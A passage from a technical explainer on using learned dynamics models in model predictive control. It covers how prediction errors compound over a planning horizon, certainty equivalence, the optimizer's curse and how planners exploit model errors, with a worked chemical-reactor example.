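# Learned models inside model predictive control: the risks of acting on their uncertainty estimates

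## How a controller plans with a learned model

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a physical system by planning a short way ahead, carrying out the beginning of the plan, and then planning again from the system's new state. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s, and it is now also used in power systems, cars, aircraft and robots. Much of its appeal is that engineers can specify limits directly. If they require a temperature to stay below some value, the controller searches only among plans that respect that limit.

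Every such controller contains a model, a function that predicts the system's next state from its current state and an action. A learned model is one fitted to data. Engineers also call it a surrogate, or a world model if it makes predictions in a learned internal representation. Control engineers have long fitted models to data, and industrial MPC has mostly used simple linear formulas fitted to plant measurements. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) attribute the new difficulty to the scale and opacity of modern methods, since a neural network can capture far more complicated behaviour than a linear formula but is much harder to verify.

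### The loop and the problem it solves

At each time step the controller goes through the same cycle:

1. It measures the current state of the system, or estimates it from sensor readings.
2. It simulates candidate plans in the model. A plan is a sequence of actions, and the simulation yields the sequence of states that should follow from them.
3. It scores each plan and rules out those that break a limit.
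4. It executes the first action of the best plan, or the first few.
5. It measures again and starts over. The rest of the old plan serves at most as a first guess for the new one.

The optimiser that handles the second and third steps is the planner. At time $t$ it tries to solve this problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; J = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(\hat x_k, u_k) + V(\hat x_H)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat x_0 = x_t, \qquad \hat x_{k+1} = \hat f(\hat x_k, u_k), \qquad g(\hat x_{k+1}, u_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for } k = 0,\dots,H-1.$$

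The plan is the sequence of actions $u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}$, where the horizon $H$ is the number of future steps the planner simulates. The state measured at time $t$ is $x_t$. A hat marks a prediction, so $\hat x_k$ is the predicted state $k$ steps ahead and $\hat f$ is the learned model that produces it. The function $\ell$ assigns a cost to each predicted state and action, such as the distance from a target plus the energy spent. $V$ assigns a cost to the final predicted state to account for everything beyond the horizon. Together these costs give $J$, the cost of the plan. The function $g$ encodes the limits and is zero or less when they are met. For example, if a temperature may not exceed 3 degrees, $g$ is the temperature minus 3.

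Only the measurement $x_t$ comes directly from the real system. The model predicts every later state, and the limit $g$ applies to those predictions, so a plan can satisfy the limit at every simulated step and still violate it in the plant. The value of the final state, $V$, may also be an estimate. *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks for both the dynamics and this value, and counts both among the sources of error in a plan's score.

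Replanning makes the method tolerant of a mediocre model. Nagabandi and Kahn (2017), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics*, credit it with making their robots robust to inaccurate predictions, since each new plan starts from a fresh measurement. They also found that a horizon of intermediate length worked best. When the horizon was too short, the controller acted greedily and got into situations it could not recover from. One of their simulated robots also did worse with too long a horizon, because the predictions had drifted too far from the truth.

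### Why engineers use learned models

Often nobody has adequate equations for the system being controlled. Nagabandi and Kahn worked with a six-legged robot, 10 centimetres long and weighing about 30 grams, whose gait depends on how its legs meet the floor. They trained a network on 17 minutes of the robot's random movement, then used it as the model for following set paths at high speed. The robot did best on the surface it had trained on, which suggests that the network had learned something about carpet or styrofoam that no one had modelled by hand.

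A learned model can also work from camera images, whereas a physical model needs positions and velocities, which are hard to measure outside a laboratory. Speed is another reason to use a learned model, because a planner may call its model thousands of times to choose one action, and a detailed simulation of, say, a bending body can be too slow for that. *Data-Driven Dynamic Modeling of a Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robot* (2026) describes MPC on a flexible arm with two models fitted to data. The controller tracked the desired joint angles almost as well with a computationally light linear model as with a more accurate nonlinear one. *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes another hardware test, in which a small quadrotor flew with a controller that updated 50 times a second and used models trained only on simulated data. The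 quadrotor respected its constraint in real flight but strayed further from its path than in simulation.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to plan a robot arm's movements from camera images. One network, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, turns frames into compact numerical descriptions. A second network, trained afterwards on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, predicts how the description changes when the arm moves. An operator gives the robot its task as a photograph of the desired result. The controller looks for the plan whose predicted description is closest to the description of that photograph. It executes the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

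The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arms reached a target position every time. With photographs of the intermediate stages as extra goals, they picked up a cup and put it in place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. When the task was only to grasp the box, they succeeded in 25%. For one reaching movement, the team knew the correct action and compared it with the model's scores. The action with the best score pointed the right way but moved the arm only about half as far as it should have. The arm still came within 4 centimetres of its goal in all the reaching tests shown, because an arm that stops short can cover the remaining distance under the next plan.

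Replanning did not solve every problem. The team capped each action at roughly 13 centimetres, because larger movements were unusual in the training data, and tried camera positions by hand until one worked. In both cases people decided where the model was fit to use, and the controller had no way to do so. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) scaled a successor to 8 billion parameters, but its controller still has no way to do so. The model returns one prediction for each sequence of actions, with no indication of how far off that prediction might be. Working from a single photograph of the end result, the system succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials.

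### Three common planners

When $\hat f$ is a neural network, the cost $J$ can have many local minima, and finding the lowest one exactly is usually infeasible. The crudest method, which Nagabandi and Kahn used, is to generate random plans, simulate them all, and choose the one with the lowest cost. Three refinements of this method are common.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) starts with a broad bell curve for every action in the plan and draws a batch of random plans from these curves. It simulates the batch, keeps the few best-scoring plans, and refits the mean and variance of each curve to them. After several rounds the curves have narrowed, and their means are the chosen plan. V-JEPA 2 used ten rounds of 800 samples, or 8,000 simulated plans, to choose one action, which took 16 seconds on a single graphics card. Assran and colleagues ran the same search with Cosmos, a learned model that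 generates full video, and it took 4 minutes for a tenth as many plans, making it 150 times slower per plan.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples plans, scattering them around the one left over from the previous time step, but it averages them all with weights proportional to $e^{-J/\lambda}$, so that low-cost plans count for much more than high-cost ones. The parameter $\lambda$, called the temperature, sets how sharply the weights fall off. After taking the first action, the controller shifts the averaged plan forward by one step and samples around it again. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Ito, Honda and Wasa, 2026) proves that the width of the scatter also determines how strongly the controller reacts to new measurements. If the scatter is too narrow, MPPI nearly repeats its old plan and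 fails to stabilise any system whose deviations grow by themselves, even with infinitely many samples and a perfect model.

Planning by gradient descent relies on the model being differentiable, as neural networks are. The planner simulates one initial plan, computes how a small change in each action would change the cost, shifts all the actions slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. This takes far fewer simulations than sampling does, but it can lead the planner into regions where the model is wrong. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) observed this on a maze task, where the plans kept improving according to the model but got no better in the simulator that stood in for reality. This is model exploitation, the selection of plans that score well because the model is wrong about them. CEM showed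 almost no such gap on the same task. After the team retrained the model on deliberately perturbed data, gradient descent matched or beat CEM across their tasks in a tenth of the time.

### Words for uncertainty

Some models give a spread along with each prediction. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a distribution over functions, produces the spread directly. In an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task, the spread is how much their predictions differ. What the spread should represent depends on the source of the error.

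Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system or its sensors that more data does not remove, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. In an example from Schoellig and colleagues, a car crosses unknown terrain, and a model has to learn the height of the ground from noisy measurements that leave out one stretch. The measurement noise is aleatoric. The uncertainty about the unmeasured stretch is epistemic, and a well-tuned Gaussian process gives a wider uncertainty band there. When Schoellig and colleagues gave their models the wrong assumptions about the shape of the terrain, the predictions could be both wrong and overconfident, with a narrow band around the wrong curve.

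A prediction interval expresses the spread as a range with a stated probability, such as "between 2.4 and 2.8 degrees, with probability 90%". For a state with several dimensions, the range becomes a region. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the outcome falls inside. If 1,000 intervals, each stated at 90%, contain the outcome 900 times, their coverage is 90%, which matches the stated probability. If they contain it only 600 times, the intervals are too narrow. Coverage describes a set of cases, since a single interval either contains its outcome or misses it.

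### A reactor with a limit

A small example, simple enough to check by hand, shows what these quantities do inside the loop. Let $x$ be the temperature of a chemical reactor in degrees above its normal operating point, and let $u$ be the effect of the heating or cooling system over one time step, negative for cooling. The deviation one step later is

$$x' = 1.2x + u.$$

Without correction, a deviation grows by 20% a step, so 2 degrees become 2.4, then 2.88, then 3.46, which is above the 3-degree limit. Cooling must remove at least a fifth of the deviation at each step to stop the growth, so MPPI fails on this kind of system if the plans it samples vary too little.

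The controller does not have the formula. It has a learned model $\hat f$, whose one-step error is the difference between the true next state and the model's prediction. We assume that this error is never more than 0.1 degrees in either direction, so an interval of 0.1 degrees on either side of the prediction has 100% coverage one step ahead. All of the error is epistemic because the reactor has no randomness.

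Suppose cooling is expensive, so the planner minimizes the total amount of cooling in its plan. The reactor is at 2.75 degrees and would reach 3.3 without cooling. With a horizon of one step and a perfect model, the planner would cool by 0.3 and bring the reactor exactly to the limit of 3 degrees. If the model's predictions are 0.1 degrees too low, it predicts 3.2, so the planner cools by only 0.2 and the reactor reaches 3.1. Replanning does not correct this, because each new plan starts from a correct measurement but repeats the same prediction error. From 3.1, the reactor would reach 3.72 without cooling, but the model predicts 3.62, so the planner cools by 0.62 and the reactor ends up at 3.1 again. The temperature stays over the limit for as long as the model's error lasts.

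A longer horizon changes the plan. With three steps and a perfect model, the plan that uses the least cooling from 2.75 degrees is to cool by about 1.22 immediately, which brings the reactor down to 2.08, because each degree removed now lowers the temperature two steps later by 1.44 degrees. Repeating the calculation at each step holds the reactor at 2.08, further from the limit, with about 0.42 of cooling a step instead of the 0.6 needed to hold it at the limit. But this plan depends on a prediction three steps ahead, which the model computes from its own earlier predictions, including their errors, and the last predicted state is still exactly on the limit.

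With a one-step horizon, a controller given the error bound of 0.1 can aim for 2.9 instead of 3 and will never cross the limit. The bound is correct by assumption in this example, but in practice it usually comes from the same data as the model, and often from the model itself. If the model's estimate of its error is 0.02 when the real error is 0.1, the controller aims for 2.98 and the reactor can reach 3.08, which the estimate rules out. When can a controller safely act on its model's own estimate of how reliable its predictions are?

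## How prediction errors grow over the planning horizon

A planner with a ten-step horizon applies its model ten times, and after the first step, each input is a state the model predicted. Each application adds a new error, and the dynamics amplify or shrink the errors from earlier steps.

### From one step to many

Let $e_k$ be the distance between the real state $x_k$ and the predicted state $\hat x_k$ when the same actions drive both. Suppose the one-step error is never more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the real dynamics $f$ stretch differences by at most a factor $L$ per step, so that two states a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart one step later under the same action. Then

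$$e_{k+1} = \|f(x_k,u_k) - \hat f(\hat x_k,u_k)\| \le \underbrace{\|f(x_k,u_k) - f(\hat x_k,u_k)\|}_{\text{old error, stretched: } \le L e_k} + \underbrace{\|f(\hat x_k,u_k) - \hat f(\hat x_k,u_k)\|}_{\text{new error: } \le \varepsilon}.$$

The plan starts from a measurement, so $e_0 = 0$. It follows that $e_1 \le \varepsilon$, $e_2 \le \varepsilon + L\varepsilon$, and after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

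If $L$ is exactly 1, the sum is $\varepsilon H$. If $L$ is below 1, it never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, however long the horizon.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves the same bound for systems with randomness and shows that $L$ can be the smaller of the real system's stretch factor and the learned model's. For linear systems without randomness, the bound is tight, meaning that some error reaches it. In practice, $\varepsilon$ is the weak point. In the derivation above, the new error arises at the predicted state $\hat x_k$, so $\varepsilon$ has to hold wherever the plan goes, and an error measured on the training data may be a poor guide to the error there.

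The reactor from the previous section has $L = 1.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Over ten steps, the bound on the prediction error grows to $0.1 \times (1.2^{10} - 1)/0.2$, or 2.6 degrees, while the reactor's limit is 3 degrees. A model whose one-step predictions are always 0.1 degrees too low produces exactly this error.

If the plan prescribes the rule $u = -0.7x$ instead of ten fixed inputs, each input depends on the temperature at that step. The next deviation is then $1.2x - 0.7x = 0.5x$, so the stretch factor drops to 0.5 and the ten-step bound to 0.2 degrees.

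| Horizon (steps) | Error bound with fixed actions, $L = 1.2$ | Error bound with feedback, $L = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 18.67 | 0.20 |

CEM and MPPI search over fixed actions, so the left-hand column applies to their forecasts. The right-hand column shows why designers of tubes, the regions meant to contain the real trajectory, build a feedback rule into the plan.

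### What replanning can and cannot correct

Replanning also provides feedback, because each measurement resets $e_0$ to zero. An error of 2.6 degrees in a ten-step forecast therefore need not produce an equal error in the reactor. However, replanning does not remove a persistent bias, which is why the reactor stayed at 3.1 degrees in the earlier example.

Replanning also comes too late if an earlier action has already made a violation unavoidable. Suppose the cooling system can remove at most 0.5 degrees per step. At 2.5 degrees, the reactor would heat to 3 in one step without cooling, and full cooling holds it at 2.5. Above 2.5, the temperature rises even with full cooling.

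Suppose the reactor starts at 2.3 degrees and the planner again minimizes total cooling, now with a two-step horizon. With a perfect model, the planner cools by 0.26, which takes the reactor to 2.5, and full cooling holds it there. With predictions that are 0.1 too low, the planner cools by only 0.08, and the reactor reaches 2.68. Every later plan calls for full cooling, but the temperature still rises through 2.72, 2.76, 2.82, 2.88 and 2.96 to 3.05. In the biased model, full cooling can hold any temperature up to 3 degrees, so a one-step error of 0.1 raises the apparent point of no return by half a degree.

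### From state error to cost

The planner ranks plans by predicted cost, so state errors matter through their effect on that cost. If the cost of a state changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance, the predicted cost of a plan is off by at most $c\,(e_1 + \dots + e_H)$. If the reactor's cost is its deviation in degrees, summed over ten steps, the total can be off by 10.6 with fixed actions and by 1.8 with feedback.

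Asadi and colleagues derived the corresponding bound for an endless sum in which each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before:

$$\frac{\gamma\, c\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}.$$

The bound is finite only if $\gamma L < 1$, so that discounting outweighs the growth in error at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reactor fails this condition under fixed actions and has no finite bound, but with feedback the bound is 1.6.

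If every plan's predicted cost is within $\delta$ of its real cost, the plan with the lowest predicted cost has a real cost at most $2\delta$ above the minimum, because the model may underestimate the chosen plan's cost by $\delta$ and overestimate the best plan's cost by $\delta$. The gap is often smaller, because an error shared by all plans doesn't change their ranking. A constant bias in the reactor model shifts the ten-step forecast by the same 2.6 degrees for every plan, so the coolest plan in the model is also the coolest in reality. A shared error can still change whether a plan appears to meet a limit, because the planner compares each forecast with a fixed number.

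### The gap between predicted and real return

Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards, has its own version of this bound. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, in effect the cost with its sign reversed. Write $\eta$ for the real return of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) and $\hat\eta$ for the return the model predicts. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe model exploitation as an overestimate of the return by at most $C$:

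$$\eta(\pi) \ge \hat\eta(\pi) - C, \qquad C = 2 r_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \sum_{k=0}^{t} \; \sup_{(x,u)\in\mathcal E} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,u),\, \hat p(\cdot\mid x,u)\big).$$

The constant $2r_{\max}$, twice the largest reward, comes from the original theorem in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024). $T$ is the horizon, and $\mathcal E$ is the region of states and actions in which the controller uses the model. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real dynamics $p$ and the model $\hat p$ assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the supremum is its largest value over the region. The theorem is about policies trained on simulated experience, but the same argument applies to a planner if the plan replaces the policy.

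If the worst difference is $\kappa$ and discounting is negligible, the double sum is $C = r_{\max}\,\kappa\,(T+1)(T+2)$, which grows with the square of the horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\kappa = 0.01$, the possible gap over ten steps is 1.1 out of a maximum return of 10. Over a hundred steps it is 101, which exceeds the maximum return of 100, so the bound is uninformative.

This formula has no stretch factor because total variation ignores distance. It measures how likely the real and simulated trajectories are to have separated, and the bound uses the worst case for every step after that. Asadi and colleagues had criticised the measure for ignoring distance, because two distributions that do not overlap have a total variation distance of 1 however close they are. If a reactor has no randomness and its model is off by even a thousandth of a degree, $C$ takes its largest possible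 value. The bound is informative only when the system is noisy enough for the real and predicted distributions to overlap.

The formula gives two ways to reduce $C$. One is to shrink the region $\mathcal E$, which Frauenknecht and colleagues do by cutting off simulations where the members of an ensemble disagree too much. The other is to shorten the horizon, but they warn that this "may lead to myopic decisions". In the reactor with limited cooling, a short horizon does more harm than a biased model. At 2.3 degrees, a one-step planner with a perfect model does not cool at all because the next temperature, 2.76, is within the limit, even though the available cooling can no longer keep it there. A three-step planner with the biased model settles safely at 2.34 degrees, although its forecasts are off by up to 0.36 degrees.

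Experiments have found both benefits and risks in planning further ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that control improved when the simulation extended far enough to reach the target. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested the same model at search depths of one, two and four steps. Deeper search made some errors more damaging and left others harmless, depending on which part of the state they affected.

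### Objective mismatch

Training minimizes the average error over a dataset, but the bounds use the worst error in the region where the planner works. A model's average error can therefore fall while control gets worse. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. It compared each model's reward under MPC with its likelihood, the probability the model assigned to the observed transitions. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert trajectories, but there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole state space.

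In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and used a search algorithm to adjust its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions changed little except around a single peak. The experiment shows that an accurate model can still produce poor control, but it does not show how often ordinary training leads to such a model, because the search was designed to find one.

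Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, found that ordinary training can reduce a model's prediction error without improving reward. They trained networks to predict several steps ahead and used them in MPC with a CEM planner. Training on three to five steps worked best. Prediction error kept falling as they trained on longer sequences, but on two tasks the reward fell too. One of these was to catch a ball on a string in a cup, where the time step that earned the most reward gave ten times the prediction error of finer ones. The planner needs a model in which the ball cannot pass through the cup, but the model does not have to predict exactly how the ball bounces. Lutter and colleagues add that error is still useful during training, when it falls as reward rises, but is a poor guide for choosing between two trained models.

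Wang and colleagues tested whether planning depends on which parts of the state a model predicts badly, even when the total error is the same. In their simulated grid, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six matter for the task. The team added noise to a perfect model, either only to the irrelevant numbers or mostly to the relevant ones, and matched the total error to within 1%. The agent succeeded in 97% of episodes when the noise was on the irrelevant numbers and in 37% when it was mostly on the relevant ones. Part of this difference results from the experiment's design, because the planner never uses the irrelevant numbers.

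One of their trained networks learned from 12,000 random moves that rarely included picking up the key. Its total error matched that of noisy models that succeed 97% of the time, but it never reached the goal because it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up. Counting only the error on relevant numbers did not reliably identify successful networks either, since the network with the lowest error of that kind succeeded in 4% of episodes. Success depended on predicting a few rare events accurately, and errors on those events barely change the average.

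Planners that work from images show the same pattern. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of the learned model LeWorldModel on moving a point between two rooms. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. When goals were 25 frames ahead, planning succeeded more often with the more accurate versions. When goals were 100 frames ahead, planning with the two most accurate versions ended farther from the goal than random actions did, and the least accurate version performed best by far. Three versions, each trained once, are too few to establish a general rule, but the results refute the assumption that one-step accuracy alone determines how well planning works.

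Prediction error measured over several steps only partly predicts whether planning will succeed. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compared models with similar five-step errors and found different success rates, and which model did better depended on the task. However, a change that clearly raised the five-step error lowered success in all nine settings. For models that generate video, *World-in-World* (2025) reports that realistic images do not guarantee success, and that how well the prediction follows the commanded action matters more.

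### When ignoring the error is the right choice

So far the case for caution looks strong, but there is a classical setting in which the best policy is to treat the estimated model as if it were true. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied systems of the form $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is random noise and the cost is quadratic in state and action. If the estimates of the matrices $A$ and $B$ are each within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then

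$$\hat J - J_\star \le K \varepsilon^2,$$

where $\hat J$ is the long-run average cost of the controller designed on the estimate, $J_\star$ is the lowest possible cost, and $K$ depends on the system. Here $\varepsilon$ measures the error in the model's parameters, not in a predicted state.

The added cost grows with the square of the model error because the cost curve is flat at the optimum. An error of size $\varepsilon$ in the model shifts the controller's settings by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and a small shift away from the optimum raises the cost in proportion to the shift squared.

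Suppose the reactor has random disturbances, no temperature limit, and a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per step. The true growth factor is 1.2. A controller designed for 1.3 has a cost 1.5% higher than the best controller's, and one designed for 1.4 has a cost 5.9% higher, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. This relationship requires $\varepsilon$ to be small. If the estimate is so low that the controller removes less than a fifth of each deviation, the temperature and the cost grow without limit.

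Robust control, which designs for the worst model consistent with the data, tolerates larger errors than certainty equivalence. Mania and colleagues compared their result with an earlier guarantee for a robust controller, in which the extra cost grew in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Since estimation error typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples, the extra cost shrinks as $1/N$ under certainty equivalence and as $1/\sqrt N$ under that guarantee. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues have since proved a $1/N$ rate for robust control too, though with a less favourable constant, in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025). Robust control is more useful when data are scarce, because it can stabilise a system from an estimate too coarse for certainty equivalence.

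The theorem assumes linear dynamics, a known quadratic cost, a system that the actions can steer, and no limits on state or action. Fujinami and colleagues cite extensions to smooth nonlinear systems. For MPC, *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (Liu, Shi and De Schutter, 2024) bounds the performance lost by using an inaccurate nonlinear model, as a function of the model error and the horizon. Its analysis supports a longer horizon when the model is perfect and gives an approximate best length when it is not. It also assumes no limits on the state, and it requires the model to have exactly the right resting point for the system. The result does not cover a constant bias like the reactor's, which moves that point.

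Contact is even harder to handle, because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether a ball lands in the cup or hits the rim. $L$ is therefore very large there, and an argument that assumes small shifts have small effects fails.

The argument fails under hard limits, even when the dynamics are linear. The optimal plan often runs along the limit, as the reactor's did at 3 degrees. The objective is not flat there, because crossing the limit would improve it further. The violation is also proportional to the prediction error rather than to its square, so an error of 0.1 degrees causes a violation of 0.1 degrees. According to *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021), limits make the problem hard even with a known model, since the optimal controller no longer has a simple formula. The paper's algorithm treats the estimated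 model as exact in the objective and allows for its error in the constraints.

Later work makes the same division with little loss in performance. Theorists measure this loss as regret, the total extra cost over $T$ steps compared with a controller that knows the system. Without constraints, the best achievable regret grows as $\sqrt T$. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) achieved that rate with safety constraints for systems with a single state variable. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) achieved it for systems with several state variables, with constraints that must hold with a stated probability at every step. Its algorithm first picks the policy with the lowest cost under a favourable reading of the data. It then scales that policy back towards a controller already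 known to be safe, until the constraints also hold under an unfavourable reading.

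## Why an optimiser seeks out the model's errors

A plan's predicted cost can be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost. The planner cannot tell which, and it picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost out of hundreds or thousands. It therefore favours plans whose cost the model underestimates, even if the model overestimates just as often. Training does little to prevent this. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that training rewards accuracy on observed futures, whereas a planner has to rank plans, most of which nobody has tried.

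### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler, in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), described this effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. The proof is short. Let plan $i$ have real cost $J_i$ and predicted cost $\hat J_i$, and suppose that every prediction is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero. Let $s$ be the selected plan, which has the lowest predicted cost, and let $b$ be the plan with the lowest real cost. Then

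$$J_s - \hat J_s \;\ge\; J_b - \hat J_s \;\ge\; J_b - \hat J_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no plan has a lower real cost than $b$, and the second because no plan has a lower predicted cost than $s$. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. The selected plan therefore costs, on average, at least as much as the model predicted, and usually more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the same proof for values instead of costs.

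Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have the same real cost, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest prediction will be about 3.2 below the real cost. With 10 plans, it will be about 1.5 below.

| Number of equally good plans | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average underestimate of the selected plan's cost | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

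The choice itself does no harm here, because all the plans are equally good. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but the decision may still be sound. But a controller also compares predictions with fixed limits. If 1,000 reactor plans would all end 2 degrees over the limit, and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree, about 23 of the plans will appear to stay within the limit, and the planner will choose one of them.

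The decision also gets worse when the model predicts some plans less accurately than others. Suppose 500 familiar plans have a real cost of 10 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another 500 unfamiliar plans have a real cost of 12 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 9.7 among the familiar plans and about 9.0 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will therefore pick an unfamiliar plan more than 99% of the time, and the real cost will be 12 instead of 10, even though every prediction is unbiased.

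Correlation between the errors weakens the effect, because an error shared by all plans doesn't change their ranking. If every pair of errors in the 1,000-plan example has a correlation of 0.9, the model underestimates the chosen plan's cost by only 1.0, the same as for four plans with independent errors. Plans simulated with the same network from the same starting state share many errors, so the effective number of plans is usually far below the number simulated.

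Real differences between the options also reduce the bias, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they attributed the discrepancy to a simulation error. For three options whose real values are one standard deviation apart, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.54, not 0.22 as in the original paper. At three standard deviations apart, the bias almost disappears. A planner tends to lose this benefit as it searches, because each round discards clearly worse plans and leaves candidates with similar real costs.

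### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, a distribution that describes what plans usually cost. If real costs are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the prediction for plan $i$ has error variance $\sigma_i^2$, the combined estimate is

$$\tilde J_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(\hat J_i - m).$$

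The planner then picks the plan with the lowest $\tilde J_i$. The formula pulls each prediction towards the mean, most strongly where the error variance is large. If the prior and the error variances are correct, the estimate for the selected plan is right on average, because it already accounts for how likely an extreme prediction is to be an error.

In the example with familiar and unfamiliar plans, real costs have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1. If we use those values as the prior, the best familiar prediction barely changes from 9.7, while the best unfamiliar one rises from 9.0 to 10.0. The planner now chooses a familiar plan about nine times out of ten.

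The remedy depends on a prior and error estimates that someone has to supply. The estimate of 10.0 for the unfamiliar plan is still 2 too low, because the prior treats familiar and unfamiliar plans as equally good on average. A prior that is too wide barely shrinks the predictions. If the model also gives an error of 0.1 for the unfamiliar plans, the planner chooses them again. Ben-Haim raises the same objection when he asks where the distributions should come from.

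Analysts who run many similar experiments can use the results to help decide how much to shrink each estimate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes one such method, which adapts the shrinkage to each experiment. A controller would need the error variance for each candidate plan, including plans unlike anything in its data, and would have to get it from the uncertainty estimates whose reliability is in question.

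### Following the slope of the error

The optimizer's curse needs only a list of plans and a choice among them. Planning by gradient descent is a sharper case, because the planner moves towards the errors. Write the predicted cost of a plan $u$ as its real cost plus an error, $\hat J(u) = J(u) + \xi(u)$. The slope that the planner follows is then

$$\nabla \hat J(u) = \nabla J(u) + \nabla \xi(u).$$

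A small model error can have a steep slope. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(1000u)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, which is enough to trap gradient descent in false minima.

Small slopes can also add up over many actions. Suppose a plan has 100 action values and the error has a slope of 0.1 with respect to each. If the planner shifts every value by 0.1 in the favourable direction, the predicted cost falls by 1 with no real improvement. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the prediction by only 0.1. Researchers construct adversarial examples for image classifiers in the same way, by computing how each pixel affects the output and shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that leads to the wrong answer.

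Agrawal and colleagues measured how far this goes in planning. They used DINO-WM, a learned model that predicts future images as descriptions produced by a pretrained vision network, and defined the model-simulator gap

$$\Delta = L_{\text{env}} - L_{\text{model}}.$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the squared distance between the predicted final description and the description of the goal. To get $L_{\text{env}}$, the team executed the plan in the simulator, encoded the final image, and measured the same distance. A large positive value of $L_{\text{env}} - L_{\text{model}}$ means the plan is much worse than the model predicts. In the maze task described earlier, gradient descent produced this gap but CEM did not.

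The team had two hypotheses. The first was that gradient descent might lead to states missing from the training data, where prediction errors compound. The second was that the predicted cost might be too rough a function of the actions, because training on next-state prediction does not constrain its slopes. They tested a remedy for each problem.

Online world modelling supplies the missing data. The planner makes a plan by gradient descent, the simulator executes it, and the model trains on what really happened. Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. It changes the training objective to

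$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \big\| f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\, a+\delta_a) - z' \big\|^2\Big],$$

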